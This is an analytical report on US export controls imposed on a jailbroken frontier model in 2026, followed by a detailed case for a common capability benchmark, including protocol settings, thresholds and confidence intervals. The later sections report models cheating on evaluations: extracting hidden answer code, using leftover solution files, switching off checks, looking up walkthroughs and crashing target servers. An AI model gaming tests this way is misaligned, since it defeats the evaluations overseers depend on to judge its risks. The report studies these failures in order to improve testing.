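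Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. This was legally correct, because OpenAI could have refused the government's request. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best models offline. Anthropic had received a request and then a binding letter, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might bring it a binding letter too.

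Kessler came close to confirming this when a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the executive order. By contrast, The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) had described companies as free to decline without penalty. The order contains no penalty, but the export rules that Commerce used against Anthropic do not depend on the order.

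According to several Fox Business sources, the government told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. If so, the first test of the voluntary scheme ended in a mandatory licence under a different law.

### Changes over time

In 2023, President Biden's executive order required companies to share their safety test results with the government, including whether users could get around a model's safeguards. Seventeen months after Trump revoked that order, his Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 over that kind of weakness. A company that had planned its release around the administration's first-year policy would have been unprepared for the restriction.

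Individual officials changed their positions too. David Sacks, an investor who had shaped much of the administration's AI policy, reportedly indicated in May that he would not oppose voluntary testing. He then told Trump that it could become a de facto licensing regime and that a later administration might make it compulsory, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. That month Trump dropped the stricter draft of the order. By June, Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and Axios listed Lutnick among the officials leading AI policy. When policy depends this heavily on who is in charge, similar models launched a month apart can be treated differently.

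Anthropic still faced uncertainty after the controls ended. Axios noted that Commerce can withdraw access again when it considers this appropriate.

### Differences between countries

The letter to Anthropic based its licence requirement on nationality. An American could legally have kept using Fable 5, while a British or Canadian citizen needed a licence, even one working at Anthropic in California. The rule Commerce cited is about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person.

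Allies lost tools that they had been using for defence, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The White House's September request to hold new models back from UK AISI followed the same pattern. Export controls are supposed to treat foreigners differently, but they work badly when foreigners have a substitute. If Anthropic's comparison is right, a user in Toronto who lost Fable 5 could have done the same tasks with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

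### What the industry said

Most of the complaints became public through Politico's interviews, which The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) summarises. Executives at frontier companies told Politico they considered the case-by-case approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. A senior AI executive, speaking anonymously, said the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

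Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some of the leading AI companies, wanted to avoid releases that depended on "an ad hoc process and a one-off license process" (PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" and described its effect as an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were widely available within two weeks.

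Few executives criticised the government under their own names. A policy adviser who works with the large developers told Politico that the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells", because pressing the White House too hard might bring export controls or other retaliation. This makes their public praise harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote on 26 June that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". About two weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the process had been "very productive". He may have been pleased with the outcome, or speaking cautiously with the next release in mind, or both.

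OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a fixed process that would also apply to their competitors. OpenAI hoped for a "repeatable process for future model releases" and preferred CAISI to the NSA as the government's tester, probably because it had worked with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024, while the NSA's threshold is secret. Anthropic wanted the rules written into law and "applied equally across frontier model developers". It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

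Criticism also came from outside the industry. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, told Politico that the administration's concerns were "100 percent legitimate" but that it was probably overreacting to them.

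### The July talks and the jailbreak scale

Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that by 1 July the government was in advanced talks with companies about voluntary standards for releasing models. The standards would address three of the companies' complaints by setting benchmarks and timelines and clarifying who could use the models in the United States and abroad. The Next Web described the aim as replacing case-by-case negotiation with defined benchmarks. It also reported that a dispute among Commerce, national security officials and pro-industry aides had already stalled the executive order.

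The Financial Times said an announcement could come within a week, but on 10 July Axios reported that the two sides were still working on the framework. The finished framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of what was under discussion in July, including the benchmarks, is in it.

There was also no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that export controls might have been avoidable if such a scale had existed. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it.

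In the Fable 5 case, the two sides would have scored the technique differently on the proposed scale. Anthropic said it gave an attacker almost nothing, since weaker models could do the same work, and covered only a narrow task. Officials said it opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, which would mean a high score for both attacker gain and breadth. Testers could have settled this factual dispute within days by trying the technique on a range of harder tasks. Someone would still have had to decide what score justifies taking a product away from its users, and companies wrote the draft scale that would judge their own products. Anthropic proposed using the scale to set its own response, but that does not bind the government.

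### The government's defence

A White House official told CNBC in July that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. That describes Google's case well and was formally true of OpenAI, but Anthropic lost control of both decisions for 18 days.

The better defence is that different models pose different risks. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler told the committee that the decision to restrict Anthropic's models "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Fable 5 was already in public use when officials heard about the jailbreak, whereas OpenAI could limit its launch in advance. The government may therefore have been applying one policy at two stages, asking for restraint before a launch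 and ordering it afterwards. Officials may also have had intelligence that they could not share with Anthropic.

But officials never published the comparison this defence requires. If they had tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 with the same prompts and found a large difference, they could have said so without revealing the technique. Without that comparison, companies could not tell whether Anthropic's model was more dangerous or its executives had simply annoyed officials. The officials' complaints to Fox Business were largely about the company's attitude, which made the second explanation more believable.

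### Whether equal rules would favour large companies

Critics suspect that the large developers want uniform rules partly for commercial reasons. In late November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside AI companies. Sacks called this regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He wrote that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article.

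If a review cost a developer $3 million in staff time and computing, that would be 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $30 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $15 million. If the smaller company adapted ten models for different customers and each needed its own review, the reviews would cost $30 million, twice its annual revenue.

This argument is strongest against a rule that covers every model. A rule that covered only models above a high capability threshold would exempt most custom models, and large developers would bear nearly all of the cost. But some small models may be dangerous, especially ones that users can download and modify, so a rule designed to spare small companies could leave out real risks.

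Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, takes a more moderate view. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety concerns were genuine but their commercial position was also vulnerable. Cheaper open-weight models were catching up, and a Mozilla report in September put them just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

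But the lack of uniform rules also helps large companies. Soon after the order, Anthropic had senior technical staff in Washington and was reportedly meeting officials remotely every day. A start-up with one product and no lobbyists might have gone out of business before it got its model back. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point about the August framework, which mainly large companies have read. Small developers have reason to oppose a badly designed common rule, but private negotiation is probably no better for them.

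### What a common measurement could settle

Some of these complaints were about measurement, because the companies and the government disagreed about what a model could do or how much a jailbreak mattered. Others were about discretion, meaning officials' freedom to choose how to respond to a risk and whether to explain their choice. Most of the 2026 disputes involved both.

| Complaint | What a common test could show | What officials would still decide |
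|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 faced a standard that competitors did not | Whether the jailbreak gave users more than other models already did | How much extra risk justifies a restriction |
| Agencies disagreed with one another | Whether they were looking at the same evidence | Which agency has the final word |
| A voluntary request had an order behind it | Nothing | Whether to ask or to compel |
| Policy changed from month to month | Whether the models had become more dangerous | Whether to change the policy anyway |
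| Foreign users lost access | Nothing about who should have access | Which countries and organisations to trust |
| Officials gave no reasons | A result that they could cite | Whether to cite it |

Legal critics have focused on how much discretion the government has. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order continues a style of governing through broad executive discretion. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the voluntary framework a de facto licensing regime, a phrase Sacks had already used from the right.

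Suppose CAISI had tested the jailbroken Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on the same 100 hacking tasks, and each had solved 40. Anthropic would have had strong evidence of unfair treatment. Lutnick could still have sent the letter, because the export rules he relied on depend on the risk of a technology reaching the wrong hands and do not mention a score. If Fable 5 had solved 80 tasks and GPT-5.5 had solved 40, he would have had a good reason to treat them differently, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

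## How a common benchmark would turn test runs into a decision

Testing Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on the same 100 hacking tasks would compare them fairly only if the testers treated both models alike. A common benchmark therefore needs a protocol, a set of rules that fixes the task set, the model version, whether safeguards are on, the harness and tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating, the scoring, and who may see the tasks. Officials also need a threshold, which is part of the review standard, but they can't choose it sensibly without knowing the protocol's settings.

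### What testers must fix in advance

If testers replace five easy tasks with five hard ones, a score of 60 no longer means the same thing, so each version of the task set needs its own version number. The protocol also has to limit who sees the tasks, because a developer could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, says in its guide for outside testers, *Best Practice* (2026), that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk.

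A model's name is not enough to identify what was tested. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the first, though both had the same name. The same checkpoint can also perform differently depending on which company runs it, because some compress the model to save memory or limit how much text it can read at once. The benchmark also needs a fixed rule for safeguards, since refusals lower a score.

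The number of attempts can matter as much as the model. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten. The computing budget also affects the score, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack scores the same as one that could never have finished it.

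Testers then have to agree how to score the results. Suppose a model solves a task in one of three attempts. It gets 1 point if any success counts, 0 if it needs a majority, and a third of a point if the testers take the average. For a hacking test, counting any success makes sense, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to get in only once. The protocol must also define cheating. Models sometimes find a solution file left in the test environment, or switch off the check they are supposed to pass. One tester might give such a run full marks and another zero.

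Testers don't have to give every model the same prompt. The International Network says they should always judge answers in the same way, but that some variation in how they get the answers can be fair. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, and the second model's low score would be a poor measure of its ability. A protocol could address this by giving each model the same amount of tuning, say five days of a specialist's time.

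However, tuning needs its own tasks, because testers should not adjust their prompts on the tasks used for the final score. The network suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, so a benchmark with 100 scored tasks would need about 330 to 500 in total. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark could use a smaller share for tuning, but hard tasks are slow to make, and Zero Energy alone took five months.

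### An invented example

Imagine a government that adopts the protocol below. The protocol, the models and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task set | 100 hacking tasks, version 1.0 |
| Model version | The version the developer intends to release |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Harness and tools | One standard harness with a command line and no internet access |
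| Computing budget | 10 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Cheating | The run scores zero |
| Scoring | One point for each task solved |
| Thresholds | 40 points for a short review, 60 for a full one |
| Who sees the tasks | Testers only; developers get separate practice tasks |

A model that scores below 40 gets no further review. If a model scores from 40 to 59, officials spend ten days testing its safeguards and reading transcripts. If it scores 60 or above, they take 30 days, bring in experts who use the model to attack networks, and run additional classified tests.

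Three developers submit models called Alder, Birch and Cedar. Each model always solves some of the tasks, solves others one time in three, and never solves the rest.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| Tasks it solves one time in three | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Tasks it never solves | 58 | 25 | 17 |
| Expected score, one attempt | 34 | 55 | 71 |
| Review | None | 10 days | 30 days |
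| Expected score, three attempts | 38 | 66 | 78 |
| Review | None | 30 days | 30 days |

With one attempt per task, Birch can expect 45 + 30 × ⅓ = 55 points. Now change a single setting, so that each model gets three attempts and any success counts. Birch's expected score becomes

45 + 30 × (1 − (⅔)³) ≈ 66.

Birch has crossed the upper line and gained 20 days of review, although the model has not changed. Alder and Cedar stay where they were. If Birch's developer went to a tester that allowed one attempt, while a competitor took an identical model to a tester that allowed three, the competitor would have good reason to complain.

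The government could also allow three attempts and raise the upper threshold to 70, which would put Birch back in the short review. So a threshold of 60 means little until officials settle the rest of the protocol.

### The pieces that already exist

The NSA's classified process, with its threshold for hacking ability, comes closest to an official release test. A developer can decline to give the government early access but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, said, "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." But if a developer withholds a model, the NSA may have to wait until the model is released to test it.

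Secrecy protects the tasks from developers who might train on them and from attackers who might learn from them. But a company that suspects unequal treatment cannot check whether its competitor took the same test. The process, which Tech Policy Press calls a "classified yardstick", also leaves out biological and chemical risks.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. *AILuminate* (2025) describes the benchmark's main parts as a list of hazard categories, sets of prompts, software that judges the responses, and a reference system for comparison. MLCommons keeps its official test prompts hidden and grades each model relative to the reference. If the reference gave unsafe answers to 4% of prompts and a new model to 2%, for example, the new model's rate would be half the reference's. Relative grades help customers choose between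 chatbots, but they do not show that the reference is safe enough.

MLCommons members described the method in IEEE Spectrum when they released a prototype in April 2024. For each hazard, such as violent crime or hate, they vary how a user might raise it. A user might say he is going to make a bomb, ask how to make one, ask whether he should, or ask for excuses in case he gets caught. AI models then rate the answers as safe or unsafe, and people check some of the ratings. Having people rate every answer would be too expensive, because the members say good human ratings often cost tens of dollars per answer. At $20 each, rating 20,000 answers from one model would cost $400,000.

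The results come in layers, with an overall grade at the top, then a grade for each hazard, then details of the tests. Dark Reading's *AI Consortium Plans Toolkit to Rate AI Model Safety* gives some of the prototype's results, on a scale of risk from low to high. One unnamed model got "moderate-low" for hate after 27,250 prompts and "low" for indiscriminate weapons after about 2,300.

A chatbot can get a low risk rating on weapons from AILuminate by rarely giving dangerous answers to questions about them, even if the underlying model has the knowledge to do so. AILuminate is therefore a poor substitute for a capability test, but its hidden prompts and layered results would be worth copying in one.

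Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, sends tasks to a model, handles errors and records what happens. It doesn't measure anything by itself, but it comes with many public benchmarks. Singapore has a similar tool called Moonshot. Shared software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test, but two institutes using Inspect can still choose different tasks, budgets and thresholds.

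NIST has worked on advice for using such tools. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, and acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Under the International Network's guide, which builds on this draft, testers should run each task several times, report the uncertainty in their results, and keep full logs along with the model version, provider and settings. Testers who follow this advice would document their results well, but they would still have to choose which test to run.

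The network's guide also leaves out much of what a release decision depends on. It does not cover safeguard tests or how to interpret results, including where to set a threshold. For tests of agents, such as UK AISI's cyber ranges, it mostly refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft.

NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This addresses the problem of leaked tasks, but the programme begins with vision language models, which work with images as well as text, rather than hacking.

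### What joint testing found

The International Network has tried common testing in three exercises. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, members in the first exercise ran one model on both Moonshot and Inspect, documented what they had done, and compared their approaches. The lessons they published were about the testing, not the model. The first finding in NIST's copy of the report is about the effect that small differences in method can have. If such differences matter among institutes cooperating on the same model, they are likely to matter more between testers who never compare their methods.

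Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part of that exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

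The agents in the third exercise behaved safely less often than chatbots had in the earlier ones. In English they passed about 40% of the time, and one model reached about 57% in its best language, according to AISI's published findings. The dataset was small, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

The exercise also showed that an agent that gets confused halfway through a harmful task may look as safe as one that refuses to start, although a more capable version might finish the task. The testers concluded that human reviewers should record more than a pass or fail, including whether the agent's actions were logically consistent and whether it made things up. These records would help distinguish a lack of skill from a working safeguard, but they would make a single common score harder to produce.

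These exercises were practice for the testers, and no company's launch depended on the results. They show that institutes from several countries can run tests together, but agreeing on a method is easier when nobody stands to lose money because of the score.

### Who could keep the benchmark

Somebody has to write the benchmark's tasks, guard them, replace them and settle arguments about the rules. A security agency such as the NSA knows attack methods that it cannot share with civilians, and is used to keeping secrets. But it would struggle to explain a disputed result to a company, let alone to the public.

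A civilian institute could be more open. NIST publishes drafts and asks for comments, so developers and critics can object to a rule before it applies. The Commerce Department's testing centre also has agreements with developers and experience with biology and chemistry, though it is short of money and authority. It could divide the work with the NSA, publishing the protocol and some practice tasks while the NSA held the most sensitive cyber tasks.

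In *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, DeepLearning.AI supported a standardised set of tests but thought the market should develop it, partly because large companies might use government tests to hold back open-source competitors. An industry body would avoid government control, but large companies might still influence it.

Demis Hassabis made the most detailed proposal for an industry body in July 2026, when he was running Google DeepMind. He has since stepped down from running Google's AI work and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission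 (SEC).

Under his plan, the new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception, and would work with government agencies and national laboratories on national security. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

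Unlike the August framework, as described by people briefed on it, the plan could cover open models as well as closed ones, from any country. It also separates the score that makes a model subject to review from the result that lets it onto the market. Hassabis expected reaching the first score to appeal to developers, because being known as a "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige. A company might then want a high score on the qualifying benchmarks, whereas it would want a low one if a high score only brought delay.

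Hassabis wanted the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter and replace those that had become too easy. A model reviewed in March could then face different tasks from one reviewed in June. The body could still compare the two by running the March model on the June tasks, provided it still had access to that model. Hassabis also accepted that developers would have to help design the first tests, but wanted the body eventually to write its own and keep them hidden.

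Demis Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body working "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all supported outside testing before release and bodies that could limit access to a model they judged too dangerous. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the SEC would oversee the new organisation. It noted that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation.

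Not everyone supported the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who was writing them. His concern is reasonable, because even a technical setting can favour one company over another. For instance, a company whose models work best with large computing budgets might prefer a small one in the test.

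By late September, the three companies now intended to set up the body without government oversight, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027, with standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

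The comparison with FINRA is much weaker without government oversight. An American brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, and the SEC can overrule FINRA's decisions. A purely private AI body would depend on its members' willingness to follow its rules, and Stan reported that its enforcement powers were not yet defined. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said in an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testing needs more than measurement standards. She also wanted a way to report failed checks to the people affected, an obligation to fix problems, and clarity about who is responsible for what.

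An international network would be the natural choice to maintain the benchmark if developers are to avoid repeating the same test in every country. The existing network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they have worked through some of the practical problems. But few of their institutes are known to see frontier models before release, and the network cannot require a company to submit one. It would also have to keep the tasks secret from developers while sharing them among ten members, any of which could leak them. The members could reduce that risk by sharing only the protocol and letting one or two institutes hold the tasks.

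### The Paris call and a standard format

A limited form of international comparison may come sooner. On 9 November 2026, France published a declaration on AI safety, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the full text, in which governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability" and to create a public repository, which could include testing methods, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results.

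The Dutch text lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom, Japan, France and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

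Developers could use a standard reporting format without sharing a common benchmark. On the same form, one developer might report a cyber score of 55 from one attempt per task and another a score of 66 from three. If the form included only the score, readers would probably conclude that the second model was more dangerous. If it also included the number of attempts, the budget, the harness and the state of the safeguards, readers could at least see that the scores were not comparable. Such a form would improve on reports in which each developer chooses what to mention, and signatories could adopt it before agreeing on a set of tasks.

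The network could also help, since the declaration recognises its role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable. The National reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI, which would give it an opportunity to promote a shared format. American participation would matter most, because most leading developers are American.

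### The case for a common benchmark

The best reason for a common benchmark is equal treatment. If officials choose the protocol and threshold before they know the scores, a company's relations with the White House cannot affect which review its model gets. Officials could still make exceptions, for example because of secret intelligence, but departing from a known rule is harder to do casually than deciding case by case. The two sides in the Fable 5 dispute had no agreed measurement to refer to.

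A benchmark would also make reviews more predictable. Suppose Birch's developer runs the practice tasks two months before launch, with three attempts at each, and scores around 66. The developer can then expect a full review and schedule its final preparations for the same month. If the threshold were secret, it might learn of the review just before it had planned to launch. Predictable reviews would especially help a small company without contacts in Washington.

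Common scores would also help governments judge how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do, which requires results for older models from the same test. Officials could also measure more reliably how far open models trail closed ones. If Britain and the United States trusted each other's results, UK AISI could run the hacking tasks and its American counterpart the biological ones, instead of both testing everything. The developer would deal with fewer teams, and fewer people would need access to its unreleased model.

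A common benchmark could still encourage everyone to concentrate on whatever is easy to score. The International Network warns that automated marking favours abilities a machine can grade, even when those are not the ones that matter most. Officials could limit this problem by using the benchmark only to decide which models human experts should examine more closely. Hassabis proposed a larger role for the tests, in which a model would eventually have to pass them before it could be sold.

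A common protocol would give developers less reason to look for a lenient tester. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer that wants a quick launch benefits from a low score. If one tester allows one attempt and another allows three, the developer has an obvious reason to choose the first. Testers also need access to models, and fewer developers may come to a tester known for getting high scores. Officials can also rely on whichever agency's result supports a decision they have already made. If every tester had to use the same tasks, budget and number of attempts, their scores for the same model should be close, and neither developers nor officials would gain much by choosing between them.

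## How far a benchmark score can be trusted

Testers who share a protocol can still get a misleading score, because they can run a model only a limited number of times on a limited number of tasks. In UK AISI's first result, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. That suggests a success rate of 30%, but a model with a true rate of 15% or 50% could quite plausibly have produced the same result.

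A confidence interval shows how wide this uncertainty is. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. If a model succeeds in a fraction p̂ of n independent runs, the interval is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√[ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ] ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n ),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For three successes in ten, this gives

(0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384 ≈ 11% to 60%.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten runs, an interval of 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap a lot. If the checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, a gap of three or more successes would have appeared about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one never did. The results on The Last Ones alone are only weak evidence of that.

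The remedy is more runs. For a success rate near 50%, the number needed for a margin of 10 points either way is roughly

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ m² = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96.

At the median costs UK AISI reported for its Zero Energy range, 96 runs would cost about $16,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $41,000 for GPT-6 Astra, which a government can afford. Halving the margin of error to 5 points would take four times as many runs.

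However, 96 runs of The Last Ones would show only how well a model attacks The Last Ones. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a statistical guide published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The wider figure is less certain because the testers may, by chance, have chosen unusually easy or hard questions. CAISI and its NIST colleagues compared 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs differed clearly on the questions asked but not on the wider population.

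Birch, the invented model, has an expected score of 55 on 100 hacking tasks. On those tasks, luck would move the score by about 5 points either way, and Birch would reach a threshold of 60 about 4% of the time. If officials wrote 100 new tasks of the same kind, the margin would be about 10 points and the chance of reaching 60 about 18%. Officials care about hacking in general, so they should use the wider margin. NIST recommends narrowing the margin with repeated trials on each question and statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty. These statistical models need extra assumptions, which testers have to check.

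Two runs can get the same score by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems, but only four of those were solved in both runs.

### The harness

The largest measured effect of a harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, on the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other used OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning was set to "none". At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% with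 the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

OpenAI had come across the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long, so Sol kept having to work out the game again. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that testers should use the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize defends its minimal harness as a way to compare every company's models under the same conditions.

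A government comparing two companies should use the shared harness. To find out how much damage a model could do, it should use the strongest harness an attacker could obtain, and any paying developer can switch on the settings OpenAI described. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which is the best remedy so far, but labels help only if people read them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

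OpenAI investigated Sol's result because it wanted a higher score. A developer would have much less reason to look for a faulty setting if its model did surprisingly badly on a hacking test and so avoided a month's review. Government testers therefore have to search for better settings themselves.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which test setting caused two scores to differ. When OpenAI's results on FrontierMath differed from Epoch AI's, Epoch could only suggest explanations in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, or the scores might have differed because OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch on 290.

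### What counts as a success

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
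| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

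METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That was sensible, but the trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it.

Cheating is harder to classify in a hacking test, because breaking into the test environment can itself take hacking skill. Hamin and Edelman, who searched CAISI's old transcripts for cheating in 2025, distinguish finding the answer from fooling the scoring system. Some models looked up walkthroughs online. On an internal CAISI benchmark, some crashed the target server with a crude overload attack instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, and at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success obtained this way. On two public benchmarks, the search found each kind of cheating in at most 0.3% of the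 logs. The true rates may be higher, because the search may have missed cases.

Looking up a walkthrough is weak evidence of a model's skill and should score zero. A break-in that testers didn't plan for may be more alarming than the intended solution, so they should report it separately. Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because some cheat more than others. All five models in a UK AISI study tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes and stating the rules in the prompt. Testers could also publish one score that counts cheating and one that doesn't. If a threshold falls between the two scores, officials should read the transcripts before deciding.

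### Broken tasks

A model can fail a task because the task is faulty. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that five software engineers reviewed each suspect task and judged 249 of the 731 tasks faulty, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and others were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

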